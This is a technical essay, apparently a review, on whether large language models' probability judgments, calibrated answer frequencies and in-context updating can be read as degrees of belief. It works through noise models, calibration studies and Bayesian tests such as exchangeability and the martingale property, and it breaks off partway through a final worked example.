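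### Probability theory plus noise

The cancellation in the rain example depended on convenient numbers. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, showed that random error can make some averages coherent as a rule. In their model, known as probability theory plus noise, a person estimates the probability of rain by going through remembered days and counting the rainy ones. For each day, there is a probability d that the person misreads the memory, taking a rainy day for a dry one or a dry day for a rainy one. If the true share of rainy days in memory is P, the mean estimate is

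(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

With d = 0.25, the value Costello and Watts used in simulations, a true share of 0.9 gives a mean estimate of 0.7, and a true share of 0.1 gives 0.3. Each misreading is random, but when most days are rainy, more rainy days tend to be misread as dry than dry days as rainy, so the estimates are too low on average. Averaging a million estimates would make the figure of 0.7 very precise but would not bring it closer to 0.9.

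Whether a coherence test can detect this bias depends on how many probabilities it adds and subtracts. Probability theory requires both of the following expressions to equal zero:

X = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
Z = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

Substituting the mean estimates multiplies all the true probabilities by (1 − 2d), and since they sum to zero, they still do. What remains is one d for each term, with that term's sign:

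mean of X = (1 − 2d) × 0 + d + d − d − d = 0
mean of Z = (1 − 2d) × 0 + d + d − d = d

For example, suppose the true probabilities are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.3 for both, 0.8 for either and 0.2 for B without A. With d = 0.25, the mean estimates are 0.55, 0.50, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.35. The mean of X is then 0.55 + 0.50 − 0.40 − 0.65 = 0, while the mean of Z is 0.55 + 0.35 − 0.65 = 0.25. A test based on the mean of X cannot detect the noise, however large it is. Neither can a check that the mean estimates of P(A) and P(not A) sum to 1, because the two biases cancel. For three mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case, the mean estimates sum to 1 + d, which reveals the noise.

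Costello and Watts tested these predictions by asking people to rate the probability of weather events in Ireland on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of events such as "cloudy" and "cold", and the mean of X was 0.66, very close to zero. But individual people were often incoherent. Their values of X had a standard deviation of 27.1, and in 49% of cases they committed the conjunction fallacy, rating a combination of two events as more probable than one of the events alone.

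In the second experiment, with 66 people, four expressions with one uncancelled d averaged between 22.5 and 26.5. Two expressions with two uncancelled ds averaged 48.7 and 52.7, which is about double, as the model predicts. People with higher estimated noise also committed the conjunction fallacy more often (a correlation of 0.57). Costello and Watts conclude that people's judgments follow probability theory once the noise cancels. Their evidence is the whole pattern of deviations, since a mean of zero for X alone would be much less informative.

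Averaging can make a fallacy more common. Nilsson and colleagues asked people for the same probabilities twice and found more conjunction fallacies in each person's averages than in the separate answers. In Costello and Watts's simulation of that experiment, averaging raised the fallacy rate from 16% to 19%, which they attribute to rounding. When people answer in multiples of 10%, they often give the same figure for an event and for a combination that includes it, which doesn't count as a fallacy. Averaging two rounded answers breaks some of these ties, sometimes by giving the combination a higher probability than the event.

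### Repeated judgments by language models

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied these tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England in 2025 and half about politics and society, such as whether Greece would have left the European Union by then. Each prompt asked for one probability, and they combined the answers into eight expressions that should equal zero if the answers are coherent. They ran the models at temperatures 0 and 1, and submitted each prompt five times at temperature 1.

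In all four models, as in people, the deviation from zero grew with the number of added terms minus the number of subtracted ones. The larger models deviated less, but none was perfectly coherent. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the average incoherence only slightly. At temperature 0, a model chooses its most likely tokens, so random sampling cannot have caused most of the incoherence, and averaging more samples would not have removed it.

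The repeated answers also varied in a systematic way. They varied most when their mean was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, so a plot of variance against mean has the shape of an inverted U. People's repeated judgments show the same shape. Zhu and Griffiths explain both findings with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment that Zhu, Sanborn and Chater had proposed in 2020. In this model, a person who wants to judge the probability of rain

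1. calls to mind N imagined days, each of which is rainy with probability θ;
2. counts the rainy ones, x;
3. answers (x + β)/(N + 2β), where β is the strength of a prior centred on one half.

With N = 4 and β = 1, someone who imagines four rainy days answers 5/6 rather than 1, because four cases are too few to justify certainty. The mean and variance of the answers are

mean = [N/(N + 2β)] θ + β/(N + 2β)
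variance = [N/(N + 2β)²] θ(1 − θ)

If d = β/(N + 2β), the mean becomes (1 − 2d)θ + d, which is Costello and Watts's formula. Their model attributes this result to misreading and the other attributes it to sensible caution, but no test on averages of these judgments can distinguish the two.

The variance peaks at θ = 0.5 in the Bayesian Sampler and is the same for every event in the original noise model. But Zhu and Griffiths also consider a version of the noise model that draws a limited number of cases, and they acknowledge that the language models' answers do not clearly favour either theory. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because, under certain assumptions, predicting the next word amounts to implicit Bayesian inference. They concede that a key assumption, exchangeability (roughly, that the order of the data does not matter), may not hold for individual tokens. An inverted U in the variance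 is also weak evidence for any particular mechanism. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance can never exceed mean × (1 − mean), so answers that average close to 0 or 1 cannot vary much.

The expressions have a similar weakness. Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who answered 0.5 to every question would deviate in much the same way as people do. The balanced expressions would equal 0, those with one surplus term 0.5, and those with two surplus terms 1. People and models don't answer this way, since their answers differ between events, but someone who did would pass the balanced tests without any underlying beliefs about the weather.

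### Incoherence that repetition does not remove

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) more recently tested whether noise is a sufficient explanation. They compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B. Each of their 160 items had three mutually exclusive labels, for example that one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked in separate requests whether it was the right one and whether it was not the right one. The two probabilities of "yes" should sum to 1, and under Costello and Watts's noise model their means would still sum to 1.

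The shares of "yes" for a statement and its negation need not sum to 1, as the shares of "yes" and "no" for a single question do. For Qwen3.8-27B, the probabilities of "yes" for a statement and its negation summed to only about 0.74 on average when Li and colleagues read them from the first token of the answer. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model rejected both the statement and its negation. More sampling could not correct this, because the frequency of one-word answers at temperature 1 only estimates these probabilities.

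Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average, about five times what variation between identical requests would produce. Its three single-label probabilities summed to 1.14 on average. The noise model could explain that with d = 0.14, but then Jev's negation pairs should sum to 1 on average, and they summed to 1.054. Random, symmetrical noise therefore does not fully explain either system's incoherence.

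Coherence also depended on how the model was asked. When Qwen3.8-27B stated its probabilities in writing, those for a statement and its negation missed summing to 1 by 0.122 on average, compared with 0.293 for its first-token probabilities. The sums of the written probabilities tended to be too high.

### Adding up answers about subgroups

Researchers can also combine answers to different questions. Suppose a model estimates that 60% of adults support a policy, but gives 50% for adults under 45 and 40% for older adults. If the two groups are equally large, the subgroup answers imply 45%, so the model's answers break the law of total probability.

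*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (2026) compared frontier models' direct estimates for whole populations with estimates built from subgroups. The researchers repeatedly split each population in two to form a tree of smaller and smaller subgroups, described each subgroup in a prompt, asked the models for an estimate, and combined the answers. They found widespread mismatches between the direct and combined estimates across several kinds of problem. When the prompts described a type of person, the estimates built from small subgroups were often closer to data from real people than the direct estimates were. The researchers call this pattern the macro fallacy, and it persisted when they changed the tree or the task.

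Their explanation is that the models know relevant facts about subgroups but do not reliably use them when asked about the whole population. If so, the combined figure draws on real knowledge, even though no single answer contains it. Alternatively, errors about different subgroups may partly cancel in the sum. Comparing the sum with the average of an equal number of direct answers would help distinguish these explanations, because random errors would cancel in both.

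Combining answers does not always make them more accurate. In *Latent Coherence*, models had to infer a hidden fact, such as which fault a machine had, and estimate an outcome under each possibility. The combined estimate weighted each outcome by the probability the model gave that possibility. It was closer to the truth than the model's direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. One likely reason is that the probabilities were also estimates, and their errors carried over into the combined estimate. Where DeepSeek V4-Pro was most incoherent, its largest errors were in these probabilities. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, the combined estimate was more accurate than the direct answer in 64% of the most incoherent cases.

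### Which errors more samples remove

Averaging removes errors that differ randomly from one sample to the next, and it leaves errors that the samples share. *Latent Coherence* estimated the two separately by asking some questions in three wordings and measuring the gap between the direct and combined estimates each time. The part of the gap that changed with the wording counted as noise, and the part that stayed as persistent incoherence. If the noise is independent between wordings, the typical gap after averaging n of them is

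√(persistent² + noise²/n)

Two models had the same average gap on a single wording but differed greatly in how much of it was persistent. In log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, GLM 5.3 had a persistent part of 0.11 and noise of 0.53, while Gemini 3.8 Flash had a persistent part of 0.28 and noise of 0.50. By the formula, averaging 100 wordings would reduce GLM's typical gap from 0.54 to 0.12, but Gemini's only from 0.57 to 0.28. These figures are rough because the estimates rest on 83 comparisons per model, and GLM's persistent part could be zero.

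Averaging over different questions is riskier, because it can hide persistent incoherence. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a persistent part of 0.35, but its average signed gap was only 0.14. Its direct answer was too high relative to its combined estimate on some questions and too low on others, so the errors partly cancelled, as in the rain example. To measure such errors, a researcher has to average the repeated answers to each question, take the absolute size of each question's gap, and then average those sizes across questions.

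## What calibrated answer frequencies show

An answer frequency of 70% looks more like a credence if the model is right on about 70% of the questions where it gives an answer with that frequency. Some models come close to this without being trained to. This is one of the best reasons to read answer frequencies as degrees of belief, but its strength depends on what produces the match.

### Calibration over meanings

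Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure the match in four steps:

1. Ask a model the same question 50 times at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning, whatever their wording.
3. Take the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.
4. Check whether the largest group's answer is correct.

Suppose that of 50 answers to "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", 35 name George Eliot, 10 name Charlotte Brontë and 5 name Elizabeth Gaskell. The 35 might include "George Eliot", "It was George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans", Eliot's real name. The model's confidence is 35/50, or 70%, and its top answer is correct. Researchers repeat the steps on many questions and compare confidence with accuracy. With 1,000 questions, the result might look like this:

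| Top answer's share | Questions | Top answer correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 104 | 52% |
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 90% |

This model is nearly calibrated at 50%, overconfident at 70% and calibrated at 90%. Weighting each gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the questions gives a calibration error of 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.4 percentage points.

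Grouping answers by meaning can discard the doubt they express along with differences in wording. For example, the grouping instructions in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) treat "I'm pretty sure it's X" and "X" as the same answer. Taking only a few samples also inflates the most common answer's share. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the leading answer's share averages 62% after ten samples and 56% after 50. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) avoid this bias in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* by choosing the top answer from half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half.

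### Why training on text leads to calibration

A base model learns by predicting text. For each token in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the total. Over a whole answer the losses add up to −ln P(answer), which splits into two parts:

−ln P(answer) = −ln P(meaning) − ln P(wording, given the meaning)

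The loss does not mention confidence, but misplaced confidence increases the part for meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is 70% confident on questions where it is only 60% accurate, as in the middle row of the table. If the training text gives the correct answers to such questions, the average loss from meaning at each level of confidence is

at 70%: −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696
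at 60%: −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

The model could therefore lower its confidence to match its accuracy, and so reduce its loss, by multiplying the probability of every wording of the top answer by about 0.64 and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this kind, based on the top answer's share, would reduce its loss.

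The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, but only weaker claims have been proved. It also needs an account of when the adjustment is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, and "It was George Eliot" and "It was Charlotte Brontë" start with the same words. To make Eliot less likely overall, the model must estimate at each point in the answer how likely it is to end up naming Eliot. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that if these estimates are available, a small addition to the model can make the adjustment. The model can do this without knowing the correct answer, as long as it knows which answers it is likely to give.

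Three predictions follow. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Models trained further as assistants need not be, because much of that training maximises a reward instead of minimising this loss. Answers after step-by-step reasoning need not be calibrated either, since a model often cannot predict which answer its reasoning will produce.

### What the experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Calibration did not improve with accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters did well, so a model can be calibrated even if it answers few questions correctly.

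Many of the assistant models were overconfident. The most informative comparison was between three versions of one small model, Mistral 7B. The base version was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained on example answers with the same kind of loss as pretraining. A version with additional training on pairs of better and worse answers, with a different objective, was much worse calibrated.

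Reasoning also had the predicted effect in mathematics, where the base models were calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. On grade-school problems, their most frequent answer was almost always right, although it made up well under 100% of their answers. Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause by training a small add-on to predict a model's final answers from the question alone. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three styles of answer, the models whose answers the add-on predicted well were also the well-calibrated ones. This test is impressive because the add-on never used the correct answers.

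A larger study seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that agreement between samples is underconfident after reasoning. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models. They compared four measures of confidence and found that only agreement between samples was well calibrated, even after many steps of reasoning. Part of the difference may arise because one of their main measures of calibration is the correlation between confidence and accuracy. If top shares of 50%, 60% and 70% went with accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation would be perfect, although every share would be 20 points too low. Agreement can therefore correlate closely with accuracy after reasoning and still be underconfident.

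Commercial assistants are less well calibrated on hard questions. Wang and colleagues tested five of them with 50 samples per question. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's most common answer made up 83.5% of its samples on average but was right only 48.2% of the time. Calibration errors ranged from 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 51 for Mistral Large on SimpleQA, and from 44 to 67 points on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The rough match between answer frequency and accuracy that Wei and colleagues found for o1-preview on SimpleQA is therefore not typical of assistants. Wang and colleagues describe the top answer's true share as a measure of how much a model's answers agree, not of whether they are correct.

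### An explanation that needs no believer

The argument from averages to beliefs works only if a coherent believer is the best explanation of the pattern. Calibrated frequencies now have another explanation, which covers both when and why calibration appears and refers only to a loss, a set of probabilities and adjustments that are easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues expect similar reasoning to apply to normalizing flows, a type of model that can generate images, and calibration in an image generator would hardly show that it had beliefs.

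Developers can also train for calibrated frequencies directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that rewards correct samples for agreeing with the other samples and incorrect samples for disagreeing with them. This training would improve calibration by scattering the model's wrong answers, so the improvement would not have to mean that the model had acquired more accurate degrees of belief.

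Training on logarithmic loss explains a model's calibration without assuming that the model has beliefs, but it doesn't rule them out. A weather forecaster whose pay depended on the same loss would also learn to be calibrated, and would have beliefs about rain. Deciding whether the model has beliefs therefore requires evidence other than calibration.

### Three systems with the same frequencies

Suppose three systems each answer a yes-or-no question with "yes" in 70 of 100 samples:

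- In the randomiser, every sample has a credence of 0.7 in "yes" and picks its answer at random in that proportion.
- In the divided system, every sample is certain, but 70 samples are certain of "yes" and 30 are certain of "no".
- The copier has no view. In its training text, 70% of the answers to questions like this one were "yes", and its samples reproduce that proportion.

If "yes" is correct for 70% of the questions on which they split this way, all three are calibrated. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to continue the conversation within each sample. For example, the researcher could ask how likely "yes" is, and then offer a ticket that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the answer is yes:

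| System | Probability of "yes" | Buys the ticket? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomiser | 70% in every sample | Yes, in every sample |
| Divided system | Near 100% after answering "yes", near 0% after answering "no" | Only after answering "yes" |
| Copier | Whatever usually follows such an answer in the training text | Whatever usually follows such an answer in the training text |

The samples that answered "no" best distinguish a randomiser from a divided system. In those samples, a randomiser should still assign "yes" the higher probability and buy the ticket, while a divided system should refuse it.

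The copier is harder to detect, because its training text includes people discussing their doubts and their bets. One way to detect it is to ask about a consequence that writers rarely mention. If the original question was whether a certain bridge was open in 1890, the researcher could ask whether a postman could have walked across it that year. A randomiser should still give a probability of about 70%, or a little less. The copier's answer would depend on different texts, so there is no reason to expect it to agree with the first.

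Another test is to ask about topics on which writers are often wrong. The training explanation accounts for calibration only on questions that resemble the training text and whose correct answers are the ones the text tends to give. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore say that poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, would be consistent with their theory. A copier should also do badly on such questions, whereas a believer that had weighed the evidence could do better than the texts it learned from.

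In these tests, as in any retest within one conversation, the first answer can influence the next. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that assistant models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it comes from a user. A randomiser with this habit would favour whichever answer it had already drawn, and so would look like a divided system. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* treats the habit as a basic cause of assistants' miscalibration. A researcher could reduce the effect by attributing the first answer to someone else before asking about it, or by offering the ticket before asking for an answer. Asking for a probability also requires assuming that a stated probability measures belief.

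### A believer who wants to be right

A believer with a credence of 0.7 in "yes" who wanted to be right would answer "yes" every time, and would expect to be right with probability 0.7. Answering "yes" at random 70% of the time and "no" the rest would lower this to 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that estimating a distribution and giving the best response are different tasks, and that a system that aims to give accurate answers should put all its probability on its best guess. It would then give the same answer every time it was asked a given question. If it were right on 70% of questions, its calibration error would be 30 points, even if it had a perfectly calibrated credence of 0.7 each time. Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers who call such a model overconfident are making a category error. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM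 Evaluation* adds a reason to expect this behaviour from assistants. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better policy on them.

If Wagner and Abend are right, whether a model's answer frequencies are calibrated is poor evidence of whether it has beliefs and is trying to answer correctly. Such a model would ideally give its best guess every time, but real assistants don't. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's most common answer to a question made up 83.5% of its answers on average, which is much higher than its accuracy but short of 100%.

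For base models, a defender of the belief reading has a good reply. Since the sampling program makes the random draw, the 70% could be the model's own report of its credence. Logarithmic loss rewards honest reports of this kind. If someone's credence in "yes" is 0.7 and they report q, their expected loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.7. On this view, the randomiser doesn't choose its answers at random at all.

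The reply doesn't settle what the credence is about. Training rewards the model for accurately predicting the next token in a text, so the model learns the probability that the text continues with "yes". This matches the probability that the answer is yes only if people write "yes" exactly when that is the correct answer.

### Ways of speaking and chances of events

Wagner and Abend argue that the two probabilities often differ. For example, they cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention a banana's colour when it is yellow, so text overrepresents green ones. Grouping answers by meaning would not correct this, because the distortion comes from which facts people choose to write down.

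Popular errors cause a similar problem. Wagner and Abend imagine a model that answers a question about the shape of the Earth in proportion to the responses in a 2022 survey of American adults. It would say "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%. These frequencies might describe the population accurately, but one conversation in ten would contain a confident falsehood, and an informed believer would not have a credence of 0.1 in a flat Earth.

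Dice are a useful test case because everyone agrees on the correct probabilities. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) gave open-weight models of that year a text that described a fair die and ended just before the result, then measured the probability of each face as the next token. When asked directly for the probability of a face, the models almost always gave the right figure, such as 1/6 for a six-sided die, but their token probabilities usually favoured face 1. In the base models, the probability of the worst-estimated face was off by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Labels also affected the probabilities. When the text described "Left" and "Right" as equally likely, Llama-3-70B strongly preferred "Left", and putting "Right" first did not produce an equally strong preference for "Right".

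Mondal and colleagues call the token probabilities the models' revealed beliefs. On that reading, a model believes that the die is loaded while stating that it is fair. A simpler explanation, which Wagner and Abend's argument suggests, is that the token probabilities reflect how people write about dice. But they also reflect information given in the text. When the text added that the result was even, the models gave odd faces a probability close to zero, and in this case their token probabilities were generally more accurate than their direct answers.

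Wagner and Abend recommend asking models to state probabilities, since someone who reports a probability has no reason to replace it with a best guess. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated too, but attribute this to limits in the models' knowledge and reasoning.

### What frequencies reveal about mistakes

Calibration alone doesn't show that a model's answer frequencies are informative. In the table of 1,000 questions, the model was right on 734 and had a calibration error of 3.4 points. Suppose another model is right on the same 734 questions but gives its top answer a share of 73.4% every time. Its calibration error is zero, but its frequencies don't help identify which answers are wrong. Müller and colleagues warn that, in practice, a model whose confidence scores cluster near its average accuracy can have a low calibration error even though the scores are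 useless for judging individual answers.

The strongest argument for the belief reading is that real frequencies vary from question to question, and the model is more often wrong where they are low. Müller and colleagues found that agreement between samples tracked the assistant models' accuracy, while the confidence the models stated in words did not correlate with it. In 12 of 15 comparisons across models and question sets, Wang and colleagues found that the top answer's share in held-out samples had a lower calibration error than stated confidence. A signal that reliably indicates where a model is likely to be wrong functions partly as a degree of belief, whatever produces it.

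Token probabilities can be badly wrong when read directly as the probability of an event, yet still contain most of the information needed to recover that probability. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) reports a case in which a reference calculation favoured one hypothesis and the language models' probabilities almost exclusively favoured another. The researchers applied a general correction that they had fitted on separate cases. It used only the models' output and the way the question was presented, not the original evidence. The correction reduced GPT-4.1-mini's divergence from the reference from 0.521 to 0.022, where 0 means identical.

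A copier's answer frequencies could also be informative. Writers disagree more about obscure questions than about familiar ones, so a model that reproduced their disagreements would give more varied answers where it was likely to be wrong. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* notes that agreement indicates correctness when right answers cluster together and wrong ones are dispersed. Any of the three systems could produce this pattern.

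Calibrated answer frequencies would be stronger evidence of belief if a model could use the information in them when giving a single answer. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether one answer can describe the range of answers a model would give, for instance by saying that it is probably Paris but might be Marseille. They hid a word in a fresh answer and had a second model guess it, once using the description and once using 50 real samples. If the description was faithful, the guesses should match. Even advanced reasoning models struggled to write faithful descriptions on their own, but they could do so when given samples of their answers to summarise.

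A model's individual answers do not normally express how often it gives each answer, but the add-on that Nakkiran and colleagues trained shows that this is not simply because the information is missing. When a base model answered directly, the add-on could often predict its range of answers from the question alone after a small amount of training. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that a model can contain a usable estimate of its own answer frequencies. If that estimate is a credence, the evidence better supports attributing it to the model than to any one instance.

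## Bayesian on average, and Bayesian in each answer

Calibration compares a model's answers with the facts at one moment, but a believer also has to revise its beliefs when evidence arrives. Most tests of this revision use in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. For example, if a prompt lists several coin tosses, the probability that the model gives to "heads" as the next word depends on those tosses.

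Suppose an ideal Bayesian starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. After seeing k heads in n tosses, the Bayesian gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. After two heads and one tail, that is 3/5. A model's predictions might change as the Bayesian's do in every answer, or only on average.

### Order and expected change

Exact Bayesian prediction of this kind has two marks that a tester can check without knowing the prior. One is exchangeability, which means that the order of the examples is irrelevant. The Bayesian's formula uses only the counts, so the sequences heads-heads-tails and tails-heads-heads both lead to 3/5. The probabilities of the whole sequences are also equal:

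heads, heads, tails: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12
tails, heads, heads: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

De Finetti proved a converse. If a predictor is exchangeable for sequences of every length, its probabilities are those of a Bayesian with some prior π over an unknown quantity θ, here the coin's bias:

P(z₁, …, zₙ) = ∫ P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ) π(θ) dθ

The other mark is the martingale property, which requires the expected future credence to equal the present credence. After one head, the Bayesian's credence in heads is 2/3. Another head would raise it to 3/4, and a tail would lower it to 1/2. The expected credence after the next toss is therefore 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Someone who expected to be more confident tomorrow would already have a reason to be more confident today. As *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) explains, a rational agent may predict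 that its next update will be small, but not its direction.

Every exchangeable predictor has the martingale property, so a model without it cannot be an exact Bayesian on exchangeable data. Passing both tests is less informative, because even a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 passes them. It behaves like a Bayesian who is certain that the coin is fair.

### Early results on both sides

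*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates the martingale property with a drug trial of 100 patients. Halfway through, the company uses a model to generate results for the remaining 50 patients, repeats this many times and uses the average to decide whether to continue. The model's prediction for patient 51 should not change, on average, if it first generates results for other patients. If the average does change, the model has drawn information from results it made up.

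Falck and colleagues gave models 50 tosses of a simulated coin and let them continue the sequence. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range of a reference Bayesian model, with GPT-4 the main exception. When the continuation ran to 100 tosses, they deviated more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, most models drifted even over short continuations, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on an artificial diagnosis task written in words. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

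The failures over 100 tosses are the weaker part of this evidence. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each toss would do so at least once in 63% of sequences that long. Falck and colleagues recognised this problem and therefore relied mainly on short continuations, which makes the drift on bell-curve data harder to dismiss.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion using tosses from outside the model. All the models they tested favoured heads before seeing any tosses. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on base models, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Example tosses had much more effect. As few as three brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's real bias, though even 100 did not remove the error completely.

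To study how models update, Gupta and colleagues showed them 100 tosses from a coin that changed from 75% heads to 25% heads halfway through. The predictions fitted a Bayesian rule that discounts older evidence by a factor γ. The rule keeps two running totals, a for heads and b for tails, and predicts heads with probability a/(a + b). At each toss, it multiplies both totals by γ and adds 1 to the total for the side that came up. With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its assistant version. At those values, a toss ten places back counts 28% as much as the latest one in the base version, and less than 0.1% as much in the assistant version.

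A discount makes order matter. Suppose γ = 0.5 and both totals start at 1. Heads followed by tails leaves a heads total of 0.75 and a tails total of 1.25, so the predicted probability of heads is 0.375. Tails followed by heads gives 0.625. The ordinary Bayesian predicts 0.5 in both cases. The discounted rule still has the martingale property, since its first prediction of 0.5 is equally likely to become 0.75 or 0.25. A model that followed this rule would pass Falck and colleagues' main test even though it was not exchangeable.

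The discount isn't necessarily a mistake, because the coin did change, and a Bayesian who suspected that it might would also give more weight to recent tosses. Gupta and colleagues claim only that the models' predictions behave in a Bayesian way, not that the models are explicitly Bayesian. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested base models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones followed Bayes' theorem more closely when a prompt supplied evidence.

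### What averaging over orders shows

If order changes a model's predictions, the predictions might still be Bayesian once someone averages them over many orders. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, list this among earlier findings, describing models as Bayesian only in expectation over orderings of the context. The case for it depends on a theorem about logarithmic loss, the quantity that training a base model reduces:

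expected loss of one ordering = loss of the order-averaged predictor + a gap that is never negative

The order-averaged predictor shows the model the same examples in many orders and takes the mean of its probabilities. Suppose a model sees two heads and two tails and leans towards whatever came last. With logarithms to base 2, the losses in bits are:

| | Probability of heads | Loss if heads | Loss if tails |
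|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, tails, heads, heads | 0.7 | 0.515 | 1.737 |
| Heads, heads, tails, tails | 0.3 | 1.737 | 0.515 |
| Mean loss of the two orderings | | 1.126 | 1.126 |
| Order-averaged predictor | 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The gap is 0.126 bits. It arises because the logarithm is concave: its curve bends downwards, so the logarithm of a mean is at least as large as the mean of the logarithms. Here log₂ 0.5 is −1, while the mean of log₂ 0.7 and log₂ 0.3 is −1.126. For any outcome y, the gap is

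log(mean of q(y)) − mean of log q(y),

where q(y) is the probability that the model gives to y under one ordering and the means run over orderings. The gap is zero only if every ordering leads to the same probability.

The theorem holds for any predictor, even a very bad one, so it is not evidence that language models are Bayesian. In the table, the averaged prediction equals the ideal Bayesian's 0.5, but neither ordering alone gives a prediction of 0.5. Whether a model is nearly Bayesian depends on the size of the two terms, which has to be measured.

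Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models come close to a Bayesian on simple data, both in a single answer and on average. Given 256 examples of a two-symbol sequence in a single order, the 7-billion-parameter model's loss exceeded a Bayesian's by 0.020 bits per prediction, and the 14-billion-parameter model's by 0.011. With four symbols, the excess was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. After averaging over orders, the models diverged from the Bayesian by about 0.002 and 0.001 bits with two symbols, and by about 0.005 bits each with four. Most of the excess in a single answer therefore seems to come from the order of the examples.

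Of these results, only those from short prompts favour the Bayesian account over simple counting. A non-Bayesian counting rule predicts each symbol with the frequency observed so far, so after four heads in four tosses it gives heads a probability of 1, whereas the reference Bayesian gives 0.9. With four examples of two symbols, the smaller model's averaged predictions were 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian than to the counting rule. The difference fell to 0.007 bits with 16 examples and to zero with 256, because by then the two rules make almost the same predictions. The close match at 256 examples is therefore equally good evidence for simple counting.

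Much of the sensitivity to order comes from the signal that encodes each token's position in the text. When the 7-billion-parameter model ran with positions that restarted at every example, its predictions varied about 21 times less with the order. Copying the part of the model's internal state that tracks the counts from one prompt into a second moved the second's prediction more than 85% of the way to the first's, while copying a random part had almost no effect. These single predictions are better evidence than any average that the model uses the counts when it makes a prediction.

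These findings rule out exact Bayesian prediction in each answer, but they are compatible with predictions nearly as accurate as a Bayesian's. They do not show that a model computes a posterior, or that order effects are harmless. Averaging over orders is appropriate only when order carries no information. In a medical history, for instance, it matters whether a rash appeared before or after the patient took a drug.

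### A matching average without any updating

A single average that agrees with a Bayesian's prediction does not show that anything has updated. Suppose half of a model's samples predict heads with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, so that the mean is 0.5. A Bayesian who thought these two biases equally likely would also predict 0.5. An experimenter then adds one head to every prompt:

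| | Before | After one head |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian who considers both biases | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Equal shares of samples that do not move | 0.5 | 0.5 |

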